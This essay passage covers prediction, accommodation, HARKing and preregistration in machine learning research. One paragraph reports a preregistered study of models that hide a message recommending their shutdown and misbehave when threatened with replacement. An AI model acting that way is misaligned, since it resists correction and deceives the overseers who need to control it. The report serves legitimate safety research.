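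Patrick Maher imagined two people who give the same list of results for 100 coin flips. The first person has watched 99 flips, recites those results, and predicts that the last flip will be heads. The second writes the whole list before any flips and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person more about the last flip. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1 in 630 billion billion billion, so the second person almost certainly has a method of predicting them, however unlikely that seemed before.

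The philosopher Marc Lange changed the coin-flip example so that the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. The person who watched them is then about as credible as the one who wrote the list in advance, because everyone can see the pattern. The timing of a forecast is therefore most informative when we can't examine the reasons behind it.

When an explanation comes after the result, that can also be a sign that it was forced to fit. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When they found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Peter Lipton argued that scientists are imperfect judges of whether their own changes to a theory make sense, so their colleagues can reasonably be suspicious when a theory was adjusted to fit a known result.

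Successful predictions can also deserve suspicion, according to *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén 2025). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes the argument as saying that scientists are less likely to have manipulated or fabricated data if they accommodated them, meaning that they fitted their explanation to data they already had. A team that has publicly forecast a higher benchmark score has a reason to keep adjusting the experiment until the score rises, while a team with no forecast to defend can change its explanation instead.

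### A closer fit that predicts worse

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Measurements contain errors, so even a true theory rarely fits them perfectly. A theory overfits when it matches the data so closely that it also matches the errors.

Suppose the team in the contracts example fine-tunes four copies of its model on different amounts of text. Some of the variation in their scores is luck. One colleague summarizes the scores with a straight line and another with a curve, where x is the number of pages in thousands:

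line: score = 59.5 + 1.8x

curve: score = x³ − 7.5x² + 18.5x + 49

| Pages of contracts | Measured score | Line | Curve | Did the colleagues use this score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 61.3% | 61% | Yes |
| 2,000 | 64% | 63.1% | 64% | Yes |
| 3,000 | 64% | 64.9% | 64% | Yes |
| 4,000 | 67% | 66.7% | 67% | Yes |
| 5,000 | 68% | 68.5% | 79% | No, the team measured it later |
| 0 | 60% | 59.5% | 49% | No, although they knew it |

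The curve fits the first four scores exactly, while the line misses them by 0.6 percentage points on average. A commentator could explain why the curve is nearly flat between 2,000 and 3,000 pages, perhaps by saying that the model has learned legal vocabulary by then but not yet legal reasoning. But at 5,000 pages the line is wrong by only half a point and the curve by 11 points, because the curve bends to follow chance variation in the four scores.

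The last row uses an old result. Everyone knew that the model scored 60% before fine-tuning, but neither colleague used that score, so it tests the line and the curve just as well as the new measurement does.

The team could have suspected the curve earlier. Hitchcock and Sober use a measure developed by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

AIC score = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

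Here k is the number of adjustable values, two for the line and four for the curve. Higher scores are better. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the line scores −0.9 − 2 = −2.9 and the curve scores 0 − 4 = −4, omitting a constant shared by both. The line scores higher despite its worse fit, although four measurements are too few for a reliable estimate.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all the data. If we can see both theories and calculate their AIC scores, it makes no difference who predicted what. If we can't, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

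Like a statistical model, a verbal explanation of a machine learning result has adjustable parts, but nobody can count them. *Model Selection*, a chapter on Akaike's measure, notes that the danger of overfitting grows with the number of hypotheses a model contains. A commentator who is willing to explain a result by vocabulary, reasoning, sentence length or forgetting has many hypotheses to choose from, and so runs a similar risk.

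In machine learning, the number of adjustable values in a model is not always a good guide to how well it will predict new data. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data well. Researchers can recognize these cases because they test the model on data it was not trained on, but few people test a verbal explanation against results it was not devised to explain.

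### Did anyone need the result to build the explanation?

Philosophers call evidence use-novel if nobody used it to build the theory, even if they knew about it. The original model's 60% is use-novel for both the line and the curve. John Worrall developed this idea into a criterion, and in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* he denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. His criterion is whether the theorist *needed* the result to build the theory, which avoids speculation about what the theorist was thinking.

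A theory's core idea often leaves some values open. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The completed theory then fits the bands, but this fit gives almost no support to the idea that light is a wave, because physicists used the bands to calculate the wavelength. If the completed theory then correctly predicts the pattern from a single slit, that result supports both the wavelength and the core idea.

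The same reasoning applies to the line and the curve. Two of the four scores are enough to determine a straight line, so the other two tested it a little. The curve has four adjustable values and could have passed through any four scores, so its perfect fit is no evidence for it.

Data can support a hypothesis built to fit them, though some philosophers have denied this. Howson refuted them with the example of an urn containing black and white tickets. If 300 of 1,000 random draws are black, the draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black, even though someone used those draws to build the hypothesis. Worrall's account is consistent with this example, because we already have good reason to trust the theory of random draws and need the data only to estimate the percentage. Explanations of machine learning results seldom have a core idea that is so well supported.

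### Would the test have exposed the error?

Deborah Mayo's criterion is whether the hypothesis has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. Mayo's simplest example is the average exam score of a class. Someone who adds up the scores and divides by the number of students has built a hypothesis about the average from the data, but this method would hardly ever give a wrong average, so the hypothesis is well tested.

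In Error Statistics' *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo recalls how a dent in her 1976 Camaro led her to the view that the same evidence can both suggest a hypothesis and test it. She looked for a type of car whose tail fin matched the dent, and concluded that such a car had hit hers. The dent also tested this hypothesis, since hardly anything else could have left that shape.

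A DNA search works the same way if false matches are rare enough. If the police compare a sample with a million people and the chance of a false match is one in a billion per person, the chance of any false match is about 0.1%. If it is one in a million per person, the chance of at least one is 63%, and a match proves little by itself.

Searching through many weak results for something to explain is dangerous. Mayo discusses a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found some strong correlations, but with so many comparisons it was likely to find some by chance. Suppose a team tests a fine-tuned model on 20 unrelated benchmarks, each with a 5% chance of showing a false improvement. Even if fine-tuning does nothing, the team has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of finding at least one improvement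 to explain.

This seems to conflict with the Bayesian rule that only the likelihoods of the result matter. Mayo argues that the rule leaves out how often a procedure leads to error. A Bayesian can answer that the evidence consists of all 20 scores, including the 19 failures. When a team reports everything, the two approaches often lead to similar conclusions about such a search. They still differ in some cases, such as when a researcher keeps collecting data until the result looks significant.

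### Can readers judge an openly post-hoc hypothesis?

Rubin argues that explanations given after the result can deserve belief. *The Costs of HARKing* gives an example in which researchers find that students who ate an apple every day for a week were in a better mood than students who ate none. The researchers then search the literature and find a theory that vitamin C improves mood, along with evidence that apples contain plenty of it. Readers can use that theory and evidence to judge how plausible the hypothesis was without the new result, then adjust their estimate in light of the result. The result prompted the search but is not a premise of the argument, so readers don't count it twice.

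Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, distinguishes historical from contemporary transparency. Preregistration provides historical transparency by showing what researchers originally planned. Contemporary transparency means giving clear reasons for the current hypothesis, sharing the data, materials and code, and showing whether the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. Rubin argues that readers who have contemporary transparency don't need the historical kind, because they can recognize an incoherent or needlessly complicated explanation without knowing when someone thought of it.

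Coming after the result is not enough reason to dismiss an explanation, because a careful post-hoc hypothesis can be better supported than a careless one registered in advance. But readers can't see the alternatives that the researchers tried. Rubin considers a study that tests whether jelly beans of 20 colours cause acne and reports only the result for green. Shared data would reveal the other 19 results, and deleting them would be fraud.

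If the apple eaters had been in a worse mood, the same researchers might have found a theory that sugar lowers mood and evidence that apples are sugary. Shared data don't show which explanations the researchers rejected, or which they would have accepted for the opposite result, and shared code may leave out runs they abandoned early. Readers can look for an opposing theory themselves, but this is harder when a report gives only one side.

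Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, accepts that preregistration may help readers judge severity in Mayo's sense. But Popper defined severity differently:

severity = P(E | H and background knowledge) / P(E | background knowledge)

If a rise in the arithmetic score has a probability of 0.8 under the hypothesis and 0.5 without it, the severity is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, no matter how many hypotheses the researchers considered. Popper added that the result's probability without the hypothesis should be well below one half, so a rise alone would not be a good test.

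Rubin also argues, too strongly, that preregistration loses its advantage even on Mayo's account if researchers may depart from the plan, because nobody knows how many departures they would make if they repeated the study many times. Readers still learn more about the alternatives from a dated plan with one disclosed change than from no plan.

### Judging the contracts explanation

These arguments are reasons to ask what an explanation rules out, whether its parts could be swapped for others and still fit the result, and whether it has passed a test it was not built for. We can ask this of the explanation that contracts made the model better at word problems by teaching it to track conditions.

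The explanation rules out some results that could have occurred. If it is right, performance should improve more on problems with several conditions than on plain sums, and an equal amount of text without conditions should help less.

The parts of this explanation are too easy to replace. The team could swap "conditions" for "defined terms" or "long sentences" and account for the rise from 60% to 67% equally well. That rise therefore gives no reason to prefer conditions, and the team needs to test a case where the three versions predict different results.

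The existing scores may contain a use-novel result. Suppose half of the word problems involve several conditions, and the model's score rose from 50% to 62% on these and from 70% to 72% on the others. The team hadn't looked at the two halves separately when it thought of the explanation, so this result is use-novel even though the data are old. It fits the explanation, but the harder half also had more room to improve. If fine-tuning had removed the same share of errors from both halves, the scores would have been about 59% and 75%. With only 100 problems in each half, luck could easily account for the three-point differences from those scores, so the test is not severe.

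A demanding test of an explanation has to differ from the original case in a way that matters. Repeating the experiment with a new random seed would show whether the rise was luck, but would hardly test the explanation. Pizzochero and Ratti make a similar point about trained models. Their network learned to detect cancer in tissue images from one Dutch hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on new images from that hospital and 0.94 on images from another. They argue that its correct answers on new images from the same hospital are accommodations, because those images contain the patterns it was trained on.

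The team could rewrite the contracts without conditions or exceptions, keep the vocabulary and sentence length as similar as possible, and fine-tune several fresh copies of the model on each version. If only the original contracts improve the scores, the explanation has passed a test it could easily have failed, and the team has good reason to believe it. If both versions bring the model to 67%, the explanation is probably wrong. Someone might then attribute the improvement to the vocabulary, but that is a new explanation and needs its own test.

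## What has preregistration achieved in machine learning?

Preregistration has had little effect on how most machine learning researchers work, although a few teams have used it well. Two workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, reviewed papers before their authors had any results, and researchers have since published several templates for registering a study. The most informative evidence comes from two 2026 papers, which list every prediction their authors made and how it turned out. Nobody appears to have tested whether preregistered results in machine learning hold up better than others.

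Other fields use preregistration much more. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, reports that ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical trials, has more than half a million entries. Vaccaro also reports that preregistered studies in the social and behavioural sciences tend to find smaller effects and more null results than other studies. Preregistration could produce this difference by stopping researchers from choosing flattering analyses. But careful researchers may also be more likely to preregister, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference preregistration causes.

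### Explanations after trial and error

HARKing is easy in machine learning because researchers often find a method by trial and error and explain it afterwards. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, call this "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the usual way of training a network in small steps. A team starts from the best existing model and changes something, such as the number of layers. If the score rises slightly, the team keeps the change and tries another. Once the total improvement is large enough to publish, the team writes an explanation of why the new design works.

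Finding a method this way is fine, but presenting the explanation as the idea behind the design is HARKing. Readers also can't tell which changes mattered, because the team never tested the explanation separately.

Trial and error can also make test data a less reliable measure of performance. Gencoglu and colleagues cite researchers who collected new test images for CIFAR-10, a widely used image dataset, and found that the accuracy of several networks dropped by 4% to 15%. People may have spent years selecting designs that happened to suit the old images. But a later study of another dataset, ImageNet, attributed similar drops to slightly harder new images, so a drop alone doesn't prove that researchers had overfitted to the original test.

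Gencoglu and colleagues described their own field but did not measure how common HARKing is in it. They proposed reviewing papers without results. Authors would submit a hypothesis and an experimental design, reviewers would suggest improvements, and the paper would be published whatever the experiment found. They admitted that there are too few good reviewers to review every paper this way.

### Two workshops that reviewed proposals

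A group of researchers tried preregistration at a NeurIPS workshop in December 2020, after a small trial at a computer vision conference the year before. In their proposal, *The pre-registration experiment*, they complained that the field rewards papers for beating the best existing score, so authors leave out their negative results and other groups waste time discovering the same failures. Authors submitted papers to the workshop with an experimental protocol but no results, so reviewers had to judge the arguments and the design rather than compare scores.

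The organisers repeated the workshop in 2021, citing requests from the community. *The pre-registration workshop* (Albanie, Henriques and colleagues) lists three longer talks on individual papers, ten three-minute talks, and a panel on the 2020 authors' experience. The workshop pages do not give the number of proposals accepted or completed. The completion rate matters because a team that abandons an accepted proposal after disappointing early runs leaves the same gap in the literature as one that never submits a negative result.

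The format seems to have had little influence since. Both NeurIPS workshops published proceedings, each with a *Preface* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2021; Albanie, Henriques and colleagues, 2022). Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux were therefore wrong to write, in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), that such workshops had apparently led to no publications, but they seem to have been right that practice had not changed. In 2026, Vaccaro was still urging conferences to make preregistration standard for experiments on AI agents.

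One obstacle is that the workshops used a demanding version of preregistration. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) points out that most fields would call it a registered report, in which reviewers approve the plan before the experiment. Ordinary preregistration only requires someone independent to record the date of the plan.

### A form to fill in twice

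Hofman and colleagues designed a preregistration form for research that predicts outcomes from data. Such research already has a safeguard against overfitting, but it doesn't stop researchers from changing their question. They train several models on one part of the data, compare them on a second, and measure the best one's accuracy on a third, the test set, which they are supposed to use only once.

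Hofman and colleagues give an example from earlier work on how widely social media posts spread. A model can predict with close to 100% accuracy whether a post will get at least ten reposts, mainly because hardly any posts do. For predicting the exact number of reposts, the R² is only about 0.35. A team that tried both could publish only the first result, as a success, without misusing the test set.

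Researchers fill in the first half of the form before training. They state the research question, the outcome to predict, the information the model may use, how they will divide and filter the data, how they will measure success, and any simpler methods they will use for comparison. They fill in the second half after choosing a model but before testing it. They describe the model and its settings and state whether they have already looked at the test data. They can revise their earlier answers based on what they learned from training, as long as they list the changes.

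Six PhD students tried the form in 90-minute sessions. Each had to predict depression in American teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome questions and 24 possible predictors. Hofman and colleagues reminded several students to commit to a choice before training a model. One wanted to register two versions of the task, predicting a category and predicting a number. Another registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average, and kept to it even after deciding that the most common answer would be better.

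All but one of the students saw benefits in preregistration, and four mentioned that it would discourage people from choosing outcomes or measures after seeing the results. But some students worried about the time it takes, and one feared that it would limit creativity. Another pointed out that a researcher could register one plan and quietly follow a different one.

The researchers also asked what the students would do if the test score was lower than expected. Half said they would go back to the test data to improve the model, for example by trying other settings until the score rose. This would make the final score too optimistic unless they reported it, and the form they had just used was designed to prevent it. The study had only six participants, all from one university, and no comparison group working without the form. It suggests that the form makes people notice choices they would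 otherwise make without thinking, but not that it makes published results more reliable.

### The argument over language research

The most detailed debate about preregistration in machine learning concerns natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg and colleagues, 2021) argued for adopting it. On the typical form, researchers state their hypothesis, main measurements and amount of data. Fixing the amount in advance keeps them from collecting more data until the results suit them. Researchers should follow the plan as closely as they can, but unforeseen problems usually force some changes.

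Søgaard and colleagues answered with a dialogue between two invented philosophers: Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who doubts it. Søgaard and colleagues assumed that reviewers would assess the preregistered plans, as van Miltenburg and colleagues had suggested.

Socart worries that the field would lose exploratory research. In 2019 researchers found that a model trained on many languages could apply what it learned in one language to others, even when they used different scripts, and that this worked best between languages with similar structures. Socart asks how anyone could have registered those findings in advance. Zeny replies that the study was exploratory, so nobody would have had to register it. One of Hofman's six students had the same worry about an earlier project, until realising that it had been exploratory and would not have needed a plan. Zeny's answer is a good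 one, but Socart also objects that if reviewers come to treat registration as a badge of honour, supervisors will steer their students towards questions with predictable answers. Whether this happens depends on how reviewers treat openly exploratory papers.

In another example, two researchers, Ann and Bob, both expect one training technique to beat its rivals, but both find that a different technique wins on three datasets. Ann publishes this result as though she had expected it. Bob looks for other datasets until he finds three on which his favourite wins, then publishes those. Bob's paper is more misleading, even though his hypothesis did come before his results. A dated record of the hypothesis alone would therefore make Bob look better than Ann. Readers could detect Bob's selection only if the plan also named the datasets. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers in Ann's position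 should be free to reclassify their work as exploratory.

Socart's strongest point is that researchers can look at the data before they register. In his example, Hippocrates hypothesizes that the heart is the seat of compassion and that the brain is the seat of reason. He examines ten wounded soldiers, sees that only the second hypothesis fits, and registers that one. Zeny suggests registering before anyone collects the data, but few NLP papers introduce new datasets, and researchers have often worked with the existing ones for years. Researchers must register a clinical trial before they treat the first patient, but Søgaard and colleagues see no equally clear moment in NLP.

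Zeny and Socart also disagree about how much time early criticism of a design would save. Zeny argues that it would save computing time that researchers now waste on badly planned experiments. Socart accepts this but says it would not save working hours, because the reviewers are themselves researchers.

### When another run costs pennies

Seeing the results before registering is easier with a language model than in medicine, where a team can hardly run an entire trial in secret first. A researcher could ask a model the same question in fifty different ways in one afternoon, pick the version that gave the best result, register it that evening and run it again the next day. The time stamp would be genuine, and the prediction would probably come true because the researcher had already seen the result.

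Vaccaro explains the problem in terms of cost and flexibility. Experiments on people leave researchers many choices, but each new attempt takes money and time. Standard machine learning benchmarks are cheap to run, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Experiments that treat AI models as participants are also cheap to run, and they let researchers choose the model, wording, settings, number of retries and rules for interpreting answers.

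To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, people's tendency to let an irrelevant number influence their estimates. For example, someone who has just been asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 km will usually guess a greater length than someone asked about 500 km. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model family, its instructions, the questions, how far the anchor was from the true answer, how the anchor was presented and how extreme answers were handled. Some versions showed strong, human-like anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could select three models from different companies that all showed anchoring and present them as proof that the finding was robust.

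With so many versions, some would show an effect by chance. But some of the differences may be real, because models may respond to anchors under some instructions and not others. Registering one version in advance would give a fair test of that version only. Testing whether language models in general are prone to anchoring would require a plan covering many versions.

In Vaccaro's own template, researchers report the exact version of each model, the full text of every prompt, all settings and the rules for excluding answers. They also report how many prompts and models they tried during development. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one isn't necessarily wrong, but readers should know about the other fourteen. This deals with the problem of looking at results before registering only if researchers answer honestly, because private trials on a commercial model leave no public trace.

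Honest pilot runs can also bias a study. The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem in *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of what makes models act in ways people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. The first test scenarios typically produced no such behaviour, so the researchers had to revise them until some appeared.

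Suppose a team keeps revising a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model, until the model misbehaves. The team then removes the threat, and the model misbehaves less often. The drop may be partly due to luck rather than to removing the threat, because the team selected the threatening version for its high rate of misbehaviour and made no such selection for the other version. Registering both versions at this point would not remove the bias, which is already in the scenarios.

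Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this bias by trying each revision on randomly chosen models and versions of a scenario. They then collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. Features that should matter to a model pursuing its own goals, such as a threat to replace it, explained the misbehaviour about as well as other features, such as the style of the instructions. They also found no trend in either direction as models became more capable, which a team looking for a dramatic result could easily have left out.

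### Registering for a model that nobody has yet

A plan is most convincing when nobody could have run the experiment before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to guarantee this in research on language models. Researchers develop their procedure on existing models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the final experiment on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

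The protocol is meant to prevent p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. Thomas and colleagues tested it on two tasks for which they knew the right answer. In one, models judged whether 100 scientific peer reviews were written by AI. The reviews all dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers assumed that none were. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have been lower about half the time.

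Thomas and colleagues ran each task with 11 setups on 20 models. The setups differed in wording, settings and the number of items per prompt, and some of the prompts hinted at the desired answer. A setup counted as a successful manipulation if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same setup worked on the next model.

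| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figure | 0% | About 50% |
| Usable combinations of model and setup | 197 | 184 |
| Successful manipulations | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| Manipulations that failed on the next model | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |

The protocol would therefore have stopped nearly three-quarters of the manipulations. In the diary task, 24% of all usable combinations crossed the 53% line, and setups that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time. Success on one model barely predicted success on the next, which suggests that many of these manipulations were lucky results. A model that chose between the days at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. In the peer reviews, by contrast, manipulations carried over 26% of the time, about twice the overall rate of 12%, so some setups did have a lasting effect.

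A researcher who tries many setups and reports the best one is exploiting luck, and the protocol deserves credit for stopping this. But the diary results don't show that a new *model* is necessary, because new diaries might have exposed many of the same lucky results. The advantage of an unreleased model is that readers can be sure the researcher had not already tried it, whereas they would have to take the researcher's word about new diaries.

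Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered their plan on March 25, 2026, and xAI released the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Six of the seven manipulations that had worked on the last model before registration failed on Grok 4.20. This is consistent with the earlier results, but with only seven cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 97%.

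A footnote discloses a small departure from the plan. All seven manipulations in the test came from GPT-5.4, the last model before registration, which was not on the registered list of pilot models. Judging by the published scores, if the researchers had started from GPT-5.3 instead, there would have been five manipulations and all five would have failed. The departure therefore made their protocol look slightly less effective, which readers can work out only because the paper gives every score.

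The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days, which is short compared with most research projects. Real effects held up almost as well as they would have if researchers had remeasured them on the same model. Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not be enough, because four of the six models released after registration could still be manipulated with at least one setup. A dishonest researcher could secretly register many plans and reveal only the one that worked, though AsPredicted, a website that time-stamps plans, tries to prevent this by blocking nearly identical submissions.

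The protocol suits studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, as in the two tasks. It is less useful when the question is about a particular model. If the emergent misalignment team had run its experiment on a later model and found nothing, the original finding about GPT-4o could still have been correct.

### A scoreboard with twelve failures

Some researchers now publish a full record of their own predictions. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) does this in a study of how a small language model learned a grammatical rule and then stopped using it. The rule was to match a pronoun to a name, for example by continuing "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he". The model got 94% of such cases right after 925 training steps but almost none by step 3,500, although its training text still contained examples of the rule. Li and Sreedhar argue that the model increasingly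 preferred "he" because it is more common in web text overall, and that this preference eventually outweighed the cue from the name.

Of the 42 preregistered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not be scored, usually because a check on the measurements had failed. One of the failures missed its threshold by only 0.008. The preregistration also listed seven outcomes that would refute particular claims, and two of them occurred.

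Which predictions failed is more informative than how many did. Li and Sreedhar changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in the training text of a model that had kept the rule, and every prediction they could score about this held. The model followed the rule less as they changed more of the pronouns. They also expected that adding examples of the rule to the web text would bring it back, but it did not, even when the examples were three times as common as in the text that sustained the rule elsewhere. A paper that reported only the first experiment would have suggested that researchers can strengthen such rules as well as weaken them.

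Their quantitative theory, that a rule survives if the examples supporting it outweigh those supporting a competing pattern, failed too. Before counting any examples, they predicted that rules with a higher ratio of support to competition would end with higher scores. The rank correlation was +0.8 in one set of web-trained models but −0.5 in two others. Each correlation covered only three or four rules, so none is reliable. They also predicted that the two gender rules that collapsed would have the lowest ratios, but the rule for choosing between "a" and "an" survived with a ratio of 2.5, below the gender rules' 6.9.

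Li and Sreedhar then found a likely reason. Their counting program had missed every girl's name in the web text because it recognised only names that the model processes as a single unit. When they used a simpler method, the ratios for the two gender rules fell to about 0.5, and no other rule had a ratio below 1. This fits the theory very well. If they had tried the simpler method first, or had not registered the original one, they could have presented the theory as a success. Instead, they reported two failed predictions and said that the revised version still needed a test. They had already trained more models with new random seeds for that test and had not looked at the results.

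The register also helps readers judge the paper's boldest claim, that a single statistic about the training text can predict which rules survive. The predictions comparing two collections of text came true, but those ranking rules within the same collection did not.

Li and Sreedhar were right on 22 of 34 scored predictions, but this is hard to interpret as a measure of foresight because they did not say how confident they were in each one. Correctly predicting that a model would fail to learn a rule after every example of it was removed, which is unsurprising, counts as much as correctly predicting something unlikely.

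### 213 forecasts with odds

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) introduces a new version of attention, the part of a network that determines which pieces of its input to combine, and tests it on tasks such as sorting lists and finding routes. Before most of the runs, Mohsenvand wrote down the expected results, usually with odds. The published register lists 213 forecasts, of which 110 came true, 75 did not and 28 could not be scored.

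Many of the 28 forecasts concerned experiments that never took place. For example, Mohsenvand cancelled one round of training after an early check failed, which left six forecasts without a result. The rest can be used to check calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match what happens. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the many forecasts they give a 70% probability should be right about 70% of the time. The table groups the forecasts by stated probability, using the first figure where the register gives more than one.

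| Stated odds | Forecasts scored | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–25% | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 30–45% | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| 50–55% | 36 | 16 | 44% |
| 60–65% | 37 | 28 | 76% |
| 70–75% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 80–90% | 37 | 33 | 89% |
| None given | 10 | 5 | 50% |

These are good forecasts. The stated odds imply about 106 successes among the 175 forecasts with odds, and there were 105. Outcomes rated at 80% or more nearly always happened, and those rated below 50% usually did not. The forecasts at 70–75% came true less often than those at 60–65%, but each group had only 30 to 37 forecasts, so luck could explain the difference.

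The Brier score for the 175 forecasts is about 0.20 (lower is better). Someone who assigned every forecast a 60% chance, the overall success rate, would have scored 0.24. So even with detailed knowledge of the experiments, Mohsenvand could tell likely results from unlikely ones only moderately well. This is a useful benchmark for anyone outside the project who calls a result obvious. Mohsenvand gave a 50% chance that a model trained on small logic puzzles would get at least 99% right on much larger ones, and the model got 55% right. Mohsenvand later gave a 15% chance that a model would solve at least 99% of large puzzles of another type, and the model solved all of them.

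The record has some weaknesses. Many forecasts concern the same run, so a single surprise could make several of them fail together. Mohsenvand also rebuilt one system several times and scored its forecasts on the final build. Four of the 110 successes would have been failures on the first build. Mohsenvand reports this in the register and scored some other forecasts strictly. For instance, two forecasts about a mathematical proof count as failures because the proof worked only after Mohsenvand had added to it.

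### Who records the date, and who reports the changes?

Thomas and colleagues recorded their plan on AsPredicted, so an outside organisation holds the dated copy. Li and Sreedhar saved theirs in a version-control system, which stores every change to a project's files, and marked the frozen version. Mohsenvand released the registers along with the code.

Hofman and colleagues suggest using version control for preregistration, which is convenient because most machine learning teams already use it. It can also record more than a form does. Li and Sreedhar stored their scoring program before reading the data it would score, which left less room to reinterpret a prediction later. They still had to settle the exact meaning of two predictions when scoring them, but they disclosed this and said they had done it before computing the results.

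In version control, the date normally comes from the researcher's own computer, and the researcher can change it or rewrite the project's history before publishing. Readers therefore have to trust the researcher, unless the plan was already on a public website or someone else had a copy. An outside registry solves this problem with almost no extra work. A team could store the detailed plan and scoring code with its other files and send a copy to a registry on the same day.

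A time stamp cannot prove that a researcher had not already run the experiment, and an early date helps little if nobody compares the plan with the finished paper. Hofman and colleagues stress that reviewers have to make this comparison. It is much easier when the authors do it themselves.

Mohsenvand's paper reports results on CLRS-30, a benchmark of thirty textbook algorithms. In one version of the system, a theory determined the settings for each algorithm, and the average score was 97.98%, compared with 96.64% for the best published system. But Mohsenvand had changed some of the settings after seeing the first results. A table marks each affected algorithm and gives the reason for the change. The paper also reports an average of 94.77% under the settings registered before any results.

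The changes moved this version from below the best published system to above it. Most of the gain came from quickselect, an algorithm that finds the item at a given rank in a list, such as the median. The registered settings had scored only 16% on it. Mohsenvand attributed this to training on only five list sizes, with the models making errors on the sizes in between. This post-hoc explanation is plausible, and adding the missing sizes fixed the problem, but the version's overall score of 97.98% is no longer the result of a plan made in advance. The paper's main claim doesn't depend on that score. A simpler version, which used one configuration for all thirty algorithms and did not change after the results, scored 97.04%, still slightly above the best published system.

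## Which checks can a researcher or reader apply to a new result?

The best-tested check on hindsight bias is to explain how the opposite result could have happened. This reduces the bias but doesn't reliably remove it, so it can't replace a forecast written beforehand. Other checks test the explanation itself, for example by applying the same method to an untrained network to see whether it produces equally convincing explanations.

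### Explaining what didn't happen

Slovic and Fischhoff found that people showed less hindsight bias about an experiment after explaining how it could have come out the other way. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), Hal Arkes and colleagues tried a similar exercise with specialists, as Roese and Vohs describe. The specialists read a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and learned which was correct. Those who also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than the others, but they still showed some. The 2023 study by Munnich and colleagues can't confirm the benefit, because everyone in it had to explain the opposite finding.

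Expertise alone does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. The 1991 meta-analysis found a smaller bias among experts, but Roese and Vohs point out that the 2004 meta-analysis, which covered more studies and defined expertise more strictly, found no link between expertise and the bias.

Thinking of too many alternatives can make hindsight bias worse. *When Debiasing Backfires*, by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, describes two experiments on the Gurkha war, the second with 79 students. In the second, students who read that one side had won listed ways the other side could have won. They then estimated how likely the reported winner's victory would have seemed if they hadn't known about it.

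| What the students knew and did | Average probability of a win |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48.3% |
| Knew, and listed no alternatives | 58.2% |
| Knew, and had to list two | 54.3% |
| Knew, and had to list ten | 68.0% |

Asking students for ten alternatives doubled the bias, from about 10 points to 20. They listed almost nine on average but found it difficult, and probably took the difficulty as a sign that the war was unlikely to have ended differently. Asking for two reduced the bias by about four points, which was not statistically significant. With only about 20 students in each group, the true effect of asking for two could plausibly be anything from a 13-point reduction to a 5-point increase. The experiment is therefore good evidence that long lists increase the bias, but weak evidence that short ones reduce it. Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three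 alternatives.

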